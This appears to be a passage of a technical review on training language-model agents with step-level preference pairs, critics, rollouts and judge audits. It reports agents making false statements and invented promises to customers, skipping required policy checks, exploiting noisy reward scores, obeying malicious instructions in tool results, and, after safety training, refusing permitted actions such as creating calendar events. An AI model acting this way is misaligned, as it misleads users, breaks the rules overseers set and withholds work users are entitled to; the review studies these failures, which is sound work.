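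Most experiments on thresholds use chat models, where a language model grades whole answers. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three training sets of 5,000 pairs each, in which the chosen and rejected answers differed by one point, two points, and at least three points. On SysBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, the model trained on one-point gaps satisfied 80.9% of the constraints, while those trained on the wider gaps satisfied 82.9% and 83.2%. The paper's explanation is that a grader's occasional mistake can reverse a narrow gap but seldom a wide one. The same reasoning applies to a critic that grades an agent's steps, but the experiment didn't test this.

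A higher threshold also leaves fewer pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the required gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, or about 1% as many. The trained model's win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for answer length, stayed between 36.60% and 38.99%. But with the wider gap, more of the chosen answers also came from a stronger teacher model, so the result doesn't show that wide gaps alone made up for the lost pairs.

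The widest score gap isn't necessarily the best either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise found that pairs with small gaps trained chat models poorly, but it got better results when the rejected answer scored two standard deviations below the average than when it was the worst available. This fits the problem with WebArbiter's agent training data, in which many rejected actions were clicks on something that didn't exist. Such pairs have a wide gap but teach the policy little about choosing a date.

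There is no standard threshold for the Q gap to copy. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), which builds a target gap into the training loss, needed a gap of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.90 on another to cover the same 99.9% of pairs. A developer would do better to look at how the Q gaps are distributed on their own task, read some pairs just above the proposed threshold, and raise it if many of them look arbitrary.

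### What a value error does to the policy

Putta and colleagues also give a theorem about the policy that this training should produce. If the preferences follow a particular rule, the best policy under the DPO loss is

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β )

This has the same form as the best policy in the derivation of DPO, with Q in place of the reward.

The rule is the Bradley–Terry model with Q as the reward, so action a beats action b with probability σ(Q(a) − Q(b)). Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss is lowest when the model's score difference equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first action wins. In DPO, the score difference is β times the difference between the two log-probability ratios. Under the rule, the log-odds are Q(a) − Q(b). Setting the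 score difference equal to the log-odds and dividing by β gives the formula.

Dividing by β magnifies small errors in Q when β is small. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.25 in the gap between two actions multiplies the odds of choosing one over the other by exp(2.5), or about 12. If the actions are equally good and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, the trained policy takes the one the error favours 92% of the time. With β at 0.5, the same error multiplies the odds by 1.65. In the booking example, the good critic scores B 0.75 above C, and the bad one scores B 0.25 below C. At β = 0.1, the odds of B over C under the two critics differ by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

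A twelvefold change doesn't always reverse the agent's behaviour. If the reference model picks 12 June, the wrong date, 90% of the time and 19 June, the right one, 5% of the time, a twelvefold shift towards 19 June still leaves 12 June about one and a half times as likely. Wills and colleagues point out that, in general, DPO's implicit choice depends on how the policy's probabilities compare with the reference model's. A model's implicit choices can therefore match every label it was trained on while it still gives the wrong action a higher probability.

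Agent Q's labels don't meet the theorem's condition. Under the rule, an action that leads by 0.25 should win only 56% of comparisons, and one that leads by 1 should win 73%. Agent Q's threshold gives both leads the same label, as if the better action always won. A preference that always holds has infinite log-odds, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap between the two actions, and further training always lowers it by widening that gap.

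Training on hard labels therefore doesn't stop at the twelvefold shift. DPO's weight on the pair has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.44 by then, so the next updates are almost as strong as the first. The final policy depends on the length of training, the learning rate and the other pairs in the data. The exp(Q/β) formula is a useful guide to how sensitive the method is to errors, but it doesn't predict what Agent Q's policy learned.

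*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticises DPO and related methods for trusting labels in this way. When a preference is close to even, the underlying preference model implies no difference in reward, but a single hard label makes the policy learn one anyway. In the booking, any pair of equally good routes to the date picker would have this effect.

Two changes to the training would address the problem. One is to keep the label soft and train on both orders of the pair, with weights of 0.56 and 0.44 for a gap of 0.25. This meets the theorem's condition, but the first update on such a pair is only about an eighth as strong as with a hard label. The other is to use a different loss, IPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) justifies IPO on the grounds that DPO can produce a policy that always takes the same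 action. IPO gives the difference between the log ratios a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays a role similar to β. With τ at 0.2 the target is 2.5, the same twelvefold shift, and training past it raises the loss. But the target is the same for every pair, so IPO also ignores the size of the gap in Q.

Critics that compare actions head to head can also produce preferences that DPO can't fit. DPO in effect gives each action one score and derives preferences from the differences between scores. If a critic prefers B to A 90% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, those differences add up to a 98.8% preference for B over C. If the critic actually prefers B to C only 90% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the critic ranks the actions consistently. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model doesn't remove this mismatch. Soft labels computed from Agent Q's mixed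 values avoid it because each action has a single Q value.

Step pairs can work even when the theorem's condition is only approximately met. Agent Q's theorem is based on an earlier one in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), and the experiments in that paper also only approximated the condition. The experiments sampled eight wrong solutions to each problem, used rollouts to find the step in each that was least likely to lead to a right answer, and trained the model to avoid that step. This raised performance as much as an eightfold increase in training data would have. Pairing whole right and wrong solutions without locating the bad step made performance worse as the number of problems grew. Mathematical answers are easy to check, though, and a solution doesn't change by itself while the model is working on it, the way a web page can.

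### The OpenTable results

Putta and colleagues tested Agent Q on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking website, with Llama 3 70B as the base model. The table lists the versions in order of success rate.

| Training | Success rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | 67.2% | 48.6 points |
| DPO on whole runs, with outcome labels only | 71.8% | 4.6 points |
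| Step pairs from tree search, no critic in the labels | 75.2% | 3.4 points |
| Step pairs from tree search and the critic | 81.7% | 6.5 points |

The gain of 6.5 points is the most direct evidence for the value of the critic's labels, and it is larger than the gain from tree search alone. The success rate rose to 95.4% when the agent also used tree search at run time, exploring several actions before choosing one. That figure includes the effect of this different use of search, so it doesn't measure what the policy learned from the labels.

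Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on successful runs, before any preference pairs were used. *MCTS-EP* (2025) found a similar pattern in agents that plan physical tasks. Its full method succeeded on 87% of tasks. Without fine-tuning on the successful runs that the search found, success fell to 53%. Without DPO on the pairs from the search, it stayed at 87%, but the average number of steps rose from 9.9 to 11.8. Preference pairs can thus make an agent more efficient without making it succeed more often, which success rates alone would not show. This is the kind of benefit to expect from a pair such as "click 19 June" over "turn to July".

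Putta and colleagues don't report the number of test tasks, so it's hard to know how much confidence the 6.5-point gap deserves. With 100 tasks, it would be only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it would be about three and a half times the standard error. They also don't report α, so we can't tell whether the critic mostly broke ties between actions or often overruled the rollouts.

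The outcome labels also came from a model. OpenTable doesn't show whether a booking matches the request, so GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, acted as a trajectory judge and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The comparison is therefore between labels based only on GPT-4V's verdicts on whole runs and labels that also use another model's ranking of steps. If GPT-4V approved bookings with a particular mistake, the outcome labels for those bookings would be wrong, and neither a higher α nor more rollouts would correct them.

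### Why WebShop gained so little

On WebShop, the simulated shopping site, the full method beat outcome-only DPO by just 0.9 points. The DPO baseline is uncertain, because Putta and colleagues' paper gives its success rate as 37.5% in a figure caption and 40.6% in the text, a difference more than three times the gain.

Putta and colleagues attribute the contrast to task length. Their OpenTable tasks took 13.9 steps on average and their WebShop tasks 6.8. In a short run, the final result is more informative about each step, so a critic can add less. This explanation is reasonable and fits the general argument about credit assignment, but two tasks can't establish it because they also differ in other ways.

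The most important difference between the two experiments is the base model. The OpenTable agent used Llama 3 70B, and the WebShop agent used xLAM-v0.1-r, a model built for tool use. Since Agent Q's critic starts from the same base model as its policy, changing the base model also changes the critic. The critic may have added little on WebShop because the task was short or because xLAM was bad at ranking actions. The outcome labels also came from different sources. WebShop computes its score from the product bought, while GPT-4V's verdicts on OpenTable may have contained errors that gave the critic more opportunity to help. Running both base models on both sites would separate these explanations. Comparing the critic's contribution on short and long OpenTable tasks would also do so, without any further training.

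Other work on WebShop also suggests that task length only partly explains when step labels help, since they can help even on this short task. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built step pairs using tree search without a critic. The chosen actions came from the best run in the tree, and the rejected action at each step was the alternative with the lowest rollout value. They then trained a small model on the pairs with DPO and used it to choose among five actions proposed by the agent. The average reward was 0.61, against 0.50 when they trained the same small model on pairs of whole runs.

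The result isn't directly comparable with Agent Q's because Zhai and colleagues trained a separate model to select actions without changing the agent, measured average reward instead of success, and had only 100 test tasks. They also found a larger benefit on WebShop than on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia. They too give task length as one reason, although WebShop is the longer task in their comparison.

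Training on judged pairs doesn't guarantee a benefit in longer runs. *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) trained agents that operate desktop software, using pairs that a language model had scored. With a limit of 15 steps, the best version scored 9.33, about 35% higher than the untrained agent. With a limit of 50 steps, all three trained versions scored lower than they had with 15. An agent that had learned to make better single decisions should not do worse when it is allowed more steps, although a step limit isn't the same as the length of the task.

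### Later changes to the method

Agent Q builds its pairs first and trains on them afterwards. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) merges the two stages. Its method, Tree-GRPO, grows a small tree of attempts for each task during training, scores the finished attempts, and raises the probability of branches that did better than others in the same tree. Ji, Ma and colleagues prove that, in the simple case where every attempt either succeeds or fails, comparing branches within a tree updates the policy in the same direction as step-level DPO and differs only in how much weight each comparison gets.

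That weight is the policy's probability of success from the branching point multiplied by its probability of failure. It is largest when the two are equal and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, so training concentrates on points from which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Tree-GRPO did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on separate attempts, with a quarter of the rollout budget.

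Tree-GRPO needs no critic, so it avoids the risk of pairs like C over B. But if two branches lead to the same share of successes, it cannot favour the direct route over the detour, as the good critic did in the booking example. Ji and colleagues used only question-answering tasks with search tools, where a detour matters little as long as the answer is right.

Others have kept the critic and tried to improve it. Putta and colleagues name the frozen critic as a limitation of Agent Q, since it repeats the same mistakes in every round however much the policy learns. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) applies DPO to the critic itself, a small model that writes advice for a coding agent. For each stretch of the agent's work, the critic writes ten critiques, and a separate language model judges which are the best and the worst. The pair enters the training data only if the best critique is correct and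 clear and the worst is incorrect or unclear. The judge is a different model from the critic's original teacher, which avoids a model's bias towards its own output.

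## Errors that outcome rewards miss and critics can catch

Agent Q's critic raised the success rate on OpenTable by 6.5 points, but that gain doesn't show which errors the critic's labels corrected. Outcome labels go wrong in at least four situations, and a critic needs different information in each.

### Four steps that an outcome mislabels

Step five of the failed booking sets the party size to four, as the user asked, but it still receives the run's final score of 0. A critic can mark this step correct from the request and the form alone. This verdict mainly helps keep a correct step from becoming the rejected action in a preference pair.

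An attempt can also succeed even though the agent took a forbidden step. Suppose a customer-support agent refunds the correct amount but skips the eligibility check that company policy requires. The database ends up as expected, so the outcome reward is 1. The refund call looks the same whether or not the agent ran the check, so to catch the violation the critic needs the written policy and the earlier tool calls with their results. It also needs the earlier calls to notice a redundant step, such as looking up the same order twice.

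Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for policy violations on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. GPT-5 read the policy and the transcripts of runs by three models. It found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. Each model tried each task four times, and none succeeded without a violation all four times on more than 24% of tasks. These figures are GPT-5's estimates, and GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested. The violations include false statements to the customer as well as forbidden actions, so the figures don't measure how many tool calls were wrong.

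Outcome rewards produce no preference pairs when every attempt fails. Suppose a user asks for a table on 19 June, but the restaurant's website requires an unusual phone-number format that the agent never gets right. Three of its eight attempts pick 19 June, five pick 12 June, and all eight score 0. Rollouts continued from either choice also score 0. A critic can still prefer 19 June if it is told to judge whether the action follows the request. If it is told to estimate the chance of success, the correct answer is zero for both dates. Critics are most useful in cases like this, but their preferences are also hardest to check because no successful attempt exists to confirm them.

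The success check can itself be wrong. If the booking checker compares the restaurant, time and party size but not the date, the booking for 12 June scores 1. To catch this, a critic needs the request and the final reservation record, but should not see the checker's score. Cao and colleagues found several such flaws in τ-bench, including task definitions that omit legitimate ways to complete the task, contradictory reward signals, and simulator errors that let agents succeed by accident. Their judge also received the benchmark's reference information for each task, so mistakes there could have affected its verdicts. When a critic and a checker disagree, either may be wrong, and a person should review the case before anyone changes the label.

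### Planted faults in a simulated support desk

To measure what a judge misses, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors at known steps in runs of a simulated support desk with seven tools. Under the written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or escalate, and then reply. A fixed script that follows this procedure produced 100 clean runs. A second program introduced an error at one step of a run and replayed the tool calls, so the tool outputs after the error were real.

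The program planted 50 faults of each of six types. In four types, the customer receives exactly the same reply as in the clean run:

- the agent looks up the order again when it should read the policy;
- it requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist;
- it issues a refund without the eligibility check;
- it refunds an unauthorised amount.

In the other two types, the agent stops early or adds an invented promise to its reply. The support desk allows all of these errors. For example, it will issue a refund without an eligibility check, as a real payment system would.

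Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One read only the request and the final reply, while the other read every step, with instructions to check each one. The table shows how many runs each judge flagged as faulty.

| Runs | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a fault that leaves the reply unchanged | 109 | 200 |
| 50 in which the agent stops early | 50 | 48 |
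| 50 with an invented promise in the reply | 25 | 9 |
| 100 clean runs | 33 | 0 |

The reply-only judge detects none of the faults in the first row, although it flags more than half of those cases (109). Its input is the same as in the clean run, so it would have flagged the same cases without any fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund. Its flag rate in the first row exceeds its false-alarm rate only because more of the planted faults were in refund cases, which it flags more often.

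Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of clean originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty versions it flags. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, the result is 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the step judge. Anyone testing a critic that will produce training labels can use the same calculation, since a critic that rejects everything also catches every error. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the step-checking prompt flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

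Calling the first judge "outcome-only" makes the baseline look stronger than it is, because the judge has no access to the final state of the support desk. A checker with that access would have caught all 125 faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, but would have missed the other 175. Reading the steps adds something to an ordinary outcome reward for those 175 faults, and the step judge caught 77% of them.

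Most of the faults the judge missed were invented promises. Of the four invented sentences, it flagged an apology that offered a voucher all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through the six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. A critic can approve the tool calls without comparing the agent's message with them.

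The judge also has to identify the faulty step before its verdict can label a preference pair. For the five fault types in which the agent took a faulty step, the step judge located the fault in all 209 runs it flagged. Early stops were harder to locate because the fault is an action the agent failed to take.

Mohammadi then tested the effect of the judge's instructions separately from the effect of what it saw. On faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step scored 0.69 when told to assess only the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step. Taking a majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without a measurable improvement, because the samples usually missed the same faults.

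The judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, which is encouraging, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs contained a fault, a 3.6% rate would make almost half of the judge's flags false. The clean runs were also very similar to each other, since one script produced them all.

The results were weaker when the 14-billion-parameter model also acted as the agent. A rule checker and a check of the final state found faults in 13 of 60 runs, all of them early stops. The step judge flagged 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops with the same prompt and software. The 7 runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which no run with a planted fault did. The judge flagged 4 of the 47 runs that had passed the checks. All 4 repeated a tool call, so they may contain redundant steps that the checks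 didn't cover. Recall on planted faults is therefore a poor guide to how many defects a critic would miss in a deployed agent.

### Rollout labels and their blind spot

Developers who can reset the environment can run an agent repeatedly from each step and count its successes instead of using a critic. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind for agents, called IPR. It starts with successful GPT-4 runs and a smaller agent trained on them. The smaller agent takes over a GPT-4 run partway through. In the booking example, it might receive GPT-4's first five steps as history and then choose a date itself.

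A frozen copy of the agent next finishes the task five times from the expert's action and five times from the agent's own. Each action's score is the average final reward of its five runs. If the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a threshold, and the agent's run also ends with a lower reward, the two continuations form a pair, with the expert's as the chosen one. The agent trains on these pairs, on pairs of whole runs and on the successful runs. The procedure repeats for up to four rounds.

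Starting from expert runs partly helps with tasks the agent always fails. The successful expert run can still serve as the chosen item in a whole-run pair. But if all five rollouts from each action at a step fail, the scores tie and that step yields no pair.

With Llama-2-7B, IPR reached an average reward of 69.4 on shopping, database and household tasks, compared with 66.4 for ETO, which pairs whole runs. Removing the step pairs lowered IPR's WebShop reward from 71.3 to 66.4, while removing the whole-run pairs lowered it only to 70.2. The advantage over ETO may depend on the setup, since Gao and colleagues later found almost no difference between the two methods. Training on WebShop took 5.3 hours with IPR and 2.5 hours with ETO. That is manageable in a simulator, but rollouts remain impractical on a live booking site.

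Xiong and colleagues also compared the order of the actions in their pairs with a hand-written score for WebShop pages, and the two agreed in up to 82% of cases. But this test used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.35. The threshold for WebShop pairs in training was 0.01, so the pairs the agent trained on were probably less accurate.

To reduce computation, they trained a model on 70,000 labelled actions to predict the rollout scores. Using its predictions in place of rollouts gave a WebShop reward of 68.9, between ETO's 67.4 and IPR's 71.3. The predictions recovered a larger share of IPR's advantage over ETO for Llama-3-8B, even though the prediction model's training data included none of Llama-3-8B's actions.

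More rollouts reduce the noise in these scores, but a later recovery can still hide an earlier mistake. Suppose the agent picks 12 June, notices the wrong date on the next page and goes back. The run succeeds, so the wrong click gets credit. If runs succeed 80% of the time from the right date and 60% from the wrong one, five rollouts from each will score the wrong date at least as high as the right one 36% of the time. A better agent recovers more often, so outcome rewards miss more of its mistakes. These mistakes still matter because each detour adds steps, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

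*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in written solutions, where a model can reach the right answer after a wrong step. A common labelling rule makes the problem worse by counting a step as correct if just one of eight rollouts from it succeeds. If an agent that picks the wrong booking date recovers only 5% of the time, the wrong date still gets labelled correct about a third of the time. Requiring more successes rejects more sound steps on hard problems, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got worse results when they raised the threshold.

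They also tested scoring models on solutions that had a right answer but contained a wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter base model found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions after training on a public set of Monte Carlo labels, and in 38.2% after training on human labels. The two sets of labels covered different solutions, which may explain some of the gap.

### Rollout, model and human labels compared

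Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels by training a scoring model on each. The Monte Carlo labels and a language model's judgements covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels covered a separate set of 264,000. The table gives the results of two tests. In the first, each scoring model chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and the result is the share of chosen solutions with the right final answer. The second used ProcessBench, which tests whether the model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that every step is correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

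| Source of labels | Right answers when choosing from eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The three models scored close together on the first test, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better than all of them, at 66.2%. But the reversal makes sense because a model scores well on the first test by picking right answers, even if the reasoning behind them is wrong. A developer who used this test to choose a scoring model would pick the one that is worst at judging steps.

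The comparison between Monte Carlo and model labels is the most informative about critics because it is the only one that uses the same solutions for both. The Monte Carlo labels produced the better ProcessBench score on easy school problems (74.0 against 60.9), but the language model's labels produced the better score on the hardest set (36.1 against 19.8).

The two models also made different mistakes. The one trained on the language model's labels accepted at least 94% of correct solutions in every test set but located only 22% to 44% of the errors, usually because it accepted the flawed solution. The model trained on rollouts accepted just 41% of correct solutions to olympiad problems, probably because all eight rollouts often fail on a hard problem, which leads Monte Carlo labelling to mark sound steps as wrong. Critics may therefore be more useful than rollouts on tasks that the agent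 seldom completes, and less useful on tasks that it usually completes.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sources with a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the language model and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained. On ProcessBench, a model trained on this subset scored well above one trained on the full Monte Carlo set and similarly to one trained on the full set with the language model's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way and scored 73.5. It found the wrong step in 53.9% of the solutions that reached a right answer despite an error.

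The filter has a drawback that matters more for agents. If a critic rejects 12 June but the rollouts recover from it, the two sources disagree and the filter discards the example. The training data then loses some of the errors that only the critic can catch. The mathematical scoring model could still learn to recognise similar errors from other examples, but an agent that trains directly on preference pairs is never trained on the discarded one. The looser rule described for Agent Q's pairs suits agents better, because it keeps a pair when the rollouts are tied. Critical Step Optimization is stricter and uses rollouts to verify the better action.

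All this evidence comes from mathematics, where the judge is given the whole problem and rollouts don't change anything in the world. The critic's advantage could be much larger or smaller for agents.

The critic that wrote the labels in this comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is also old. It scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues prompted it directly, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. A stronger critic would probably have a wider lead over rollouts, although nobody tested one here.

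### Learning step rewards from outcomes

Some researchers argue that agents need neither a critic nor extra rollouts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, propose a method called iStar, which trains a second model to infer step rewards from the outcomes of whole attempts. In each round the agent makes several attempts at a task, and a checker ranks them. The second model trains with DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts. The reward for an action a in state s is then

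r(s, a) = β · log( π₂(a|s) / π_old(a|s) )

where π₂ is the second model's probability for the action and π_old is the agent's probability before the current update. An action gets a positive reward if the comparison of attempts has made it more likely. The agent trains on this step reward together with the final outcome.

DPO compares attempts by the sum of their step rewards. Each comparison constrains only that sum, so the model has to learn from many attempts which steps to credit. If picking 19 June appears mainly in successful bookings, while setting the party size appears equally often in successful and failed ones, picking the date should earn more. This addresses the problem of sound steps in failed attempts without step labels.

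On WebShop, iStar raised success from 77.4% with outcome rewards alone to 86.5%, averaged over three training runs. On a visual box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. In a single training run, adding the puzzle's built-in step penalties helped less than iStar did. In simulated social conversations, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, though the paper reports these as gains of 14% and 48%.

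These experiments show that learned step rewards can help, but they include no prompted critic for comparison, so they don't show that a critic is unnecessary. The method also has the same limits as outcome rewards. If all attempts at a task fail equally, there is no better attempt to learn from. If successful attempts often skip the eligibility check, skipping it can earn a positive reward. And if the checker doesn't test the date, the outcomes don't train the second model to prefer 19 June.

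In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores, such as those a critic gives, often help with choosing among finished solutions but are less clearly helpful during online reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards sometimes work better there, because the policy can learn to exploit errors in noisier step scores. The policy has fewer opportunities to do this when it trains on fixed preference pairs, since it can't search for new actions that fool the critic.

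### Labels from a program

A developer can sometimes write the rule against a forbidden step as code. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which tool results can contain malicious instructions. In the main experiment, a deterministic program, not a language model, labels the steps. It checks each tool call against fixed rules compiled in advance from a one-page policy for each group of tasks. One rule denies a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient doesn't appear in the account records.

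Yu first trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful runs that contained no denied call. These runs then served as the chosen items in only 113 preference pairs. Each rejected item was a run on the same task, cut off right after the step with its first denied call. For comparison, Yu selected the rejected runs in three other ways, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table gives results on tasks the agent had not trained on, with attacks present and the program no longer blocking calls.

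| Training | Runs with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Compliant successes only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Pairs with violation-free failures | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Pairs with any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Pairs with successful attacks | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Pairs with runs the program rejected | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

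Most of the fall in the violation rate from 37.2% to 10.3% came from the information about which runs broke a rule, since preference training on pairs with violation-free failures left the rate at 31.9%. Knowing the exact step may have helped too. In one training run, cutting the rejected runs at a random point raised the violation rate from 9.2% to 16.9%, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure that location matters. The same program supplied the labels and counted the violations, so the separate fall in successful attacks is important supporting evidence.

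The average completion rate does not show that the agent became less useful on some tasks. In one training run, completion of travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The agent stopped creating calendar events, including those that users had asked for, and no longer completed any travel task that required it to change something. It also became much less likely to send money, even when the rules allowed it. With a smaller Qwen model, violations fell by a similar amount, but the overall completion rate dropped from 48.6% to 38.0%.

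The result was more extreme in a separate test with hand-written rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. After preference training, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulations. It committed no violations and still completed 31.7% of the tasks, down from 40.0% before preference training. A developer who looked only at violations and overall success could easily miss that the agent never changed a booking.

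Yu attributes part of the problem to the training data, which must include an action in both permitted and forbidden contexts for the agent to learn when it is allowed. Otherwise the agent can fit the preference pairs by avoiding the tool altogether. Including both wasn't enough, though. The training runs contained 25 legitimate calendar events, and the agent still stopped creating them. Yu's pairs also compare whole runs with shortened ones, so the two actions are seldom taken in the same state. Pairing a permitted payment with a forbidden one at the same point might teach the distinction more directly, but Yu didn't train on such pairs.

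Code that checks for violations can also be wrong. The program found a violation in 71 successful training runs, but in 26 of them it had rejected the change the user requested. The affected tasks produced no preference pairs because none of their successful runs counted as compliant. Yu recommends first running the program on the untrained agent's attempts and checking that it allows every change the tasks require.

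Some errors are difficult to write rules for. In Mohammadi's support desk, a rule checker caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it missed all the invented promises and all the unnecessary order lookups. A stricter rule about the sequence of tool calls, added later, caught the lookups but also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that had passed the other checks. For the restaurant booking, a program can easily compare the selected date with 19 June. If the user asks for "somewhere quiet" instead, a critic or a person has to judge whether the agent chose a suitable restaurant.

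## Measuring the critic before training on its labels

Before training an agent on a critic's labels, a developer needs to know how often the critic makes each of two kinds of error. A false pass is a bad step that the critic approves, such as clicking 12 June when the user asked for 19 June. A false fail is a good step that it rejects. These errors damage a set of preference pairs differently, so the developer can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether the labels are good enough.

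### Auditing a sample of steps

An audit of the critic starts with a random sample of steps from the agent's own runs, since a critic that does well on a public benchmark may do badly on the developer's tasks. Two people label each step as good, bad or neutral without seeing the critic's verdict or each other's labels. The developer measures how often the two agree, and then they discuss their disagreements and settle on final labels. The critic judges the same steps with the prompt it will use for the training data. The developer counts its false passes and false fails against the final labels, separately for each type of task and for short and long runs.

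In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed much the same procedure for agents that use tools. Five models attempted 200 tasks from four benchmarks, and people with computer-science degrees labelled all 8,509 steps in the resulting 1,000 runs. The neutral label covered reasonable steps that made little difference, such as opening a valid link that turned out to be broken. Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

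Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who both use one label most of the time will often coincide. A statistic called Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fan and colleagues report a κ of 0.767, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps.

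The labellers could also consult official solutions and labels from three language models. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the models' labels, the new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels introduced little bias. But two of the three models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the critics that the benchmark tested, so even a slight bias towards their labels would raise their scores. Labellers in an audit should work without seeing any model's verdict.

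The labellers and the critic also have to judge steps by the same rule. Fan and colleagues count every step that depends on an earlier mistake as bad until the agent corrects it. Under this rule, a critic told only to check each action against the request would be marked wrong for passing steps seven to ten of the failed booking. For preference pairs, labellers should judge each action against the alternatives available in the same state.

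Recorded demonstrations are a poor standard for counting a critic's false passes, though they may cost less. A simple rule can label a step good if it matches the demonstrated action and bad if it doesn't. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) compared such labels with GPT-5.4's judgements on two collections of recorded tasks. The two agreed on only 74% to 82% of steps, mainly because GPT-5.4 accepted steps that the rule had rejected. Some of those steps were probably other valid routes to the goal, which the rule would wrongly count as false passes. GPT-5.4 can be wrong too, but the gap is too large to rely on the rule for this count.

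A small audit can estimate accuracy reasonably well but reveal little about each kind of error. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked two step-level critics on 200 steps before using them to filter training data for agents that operate desktop software. One critic judged an action before the agent took it and agreed with experts on 88.7% of steps. The other compared the screens before and after the action and agreed on 90.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

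The error rates are less certain. Suppose 20 of the 200 steps are bad and the critic catches 16. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. Having people label more of the steps the critic marked as bad is an efficient way to learn how many of those verdicts are right, but it doesn't help find the bad steps the critic passed, which are scattered among many more good ones.

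Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a few human labels with many labels from a judge alone. They use the human labels to compute a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. If the judge caught 16 of 20 bad steps, their default setting would give a range of about 67% to 87% for its catch rate. They then find the overall failure rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best explain both sets of labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and doing this separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative method. They wanted to estimate how often a model fails, but a developer can use the same method to estimate how many bad steps a large set of runs contains.

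### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of the critic's "fail" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of bad steps that the critic fails. Many papers on judges define both terms for the "success" verdict instead, so high precision in those papers means that the judge's "success" verdicts are usually correct.

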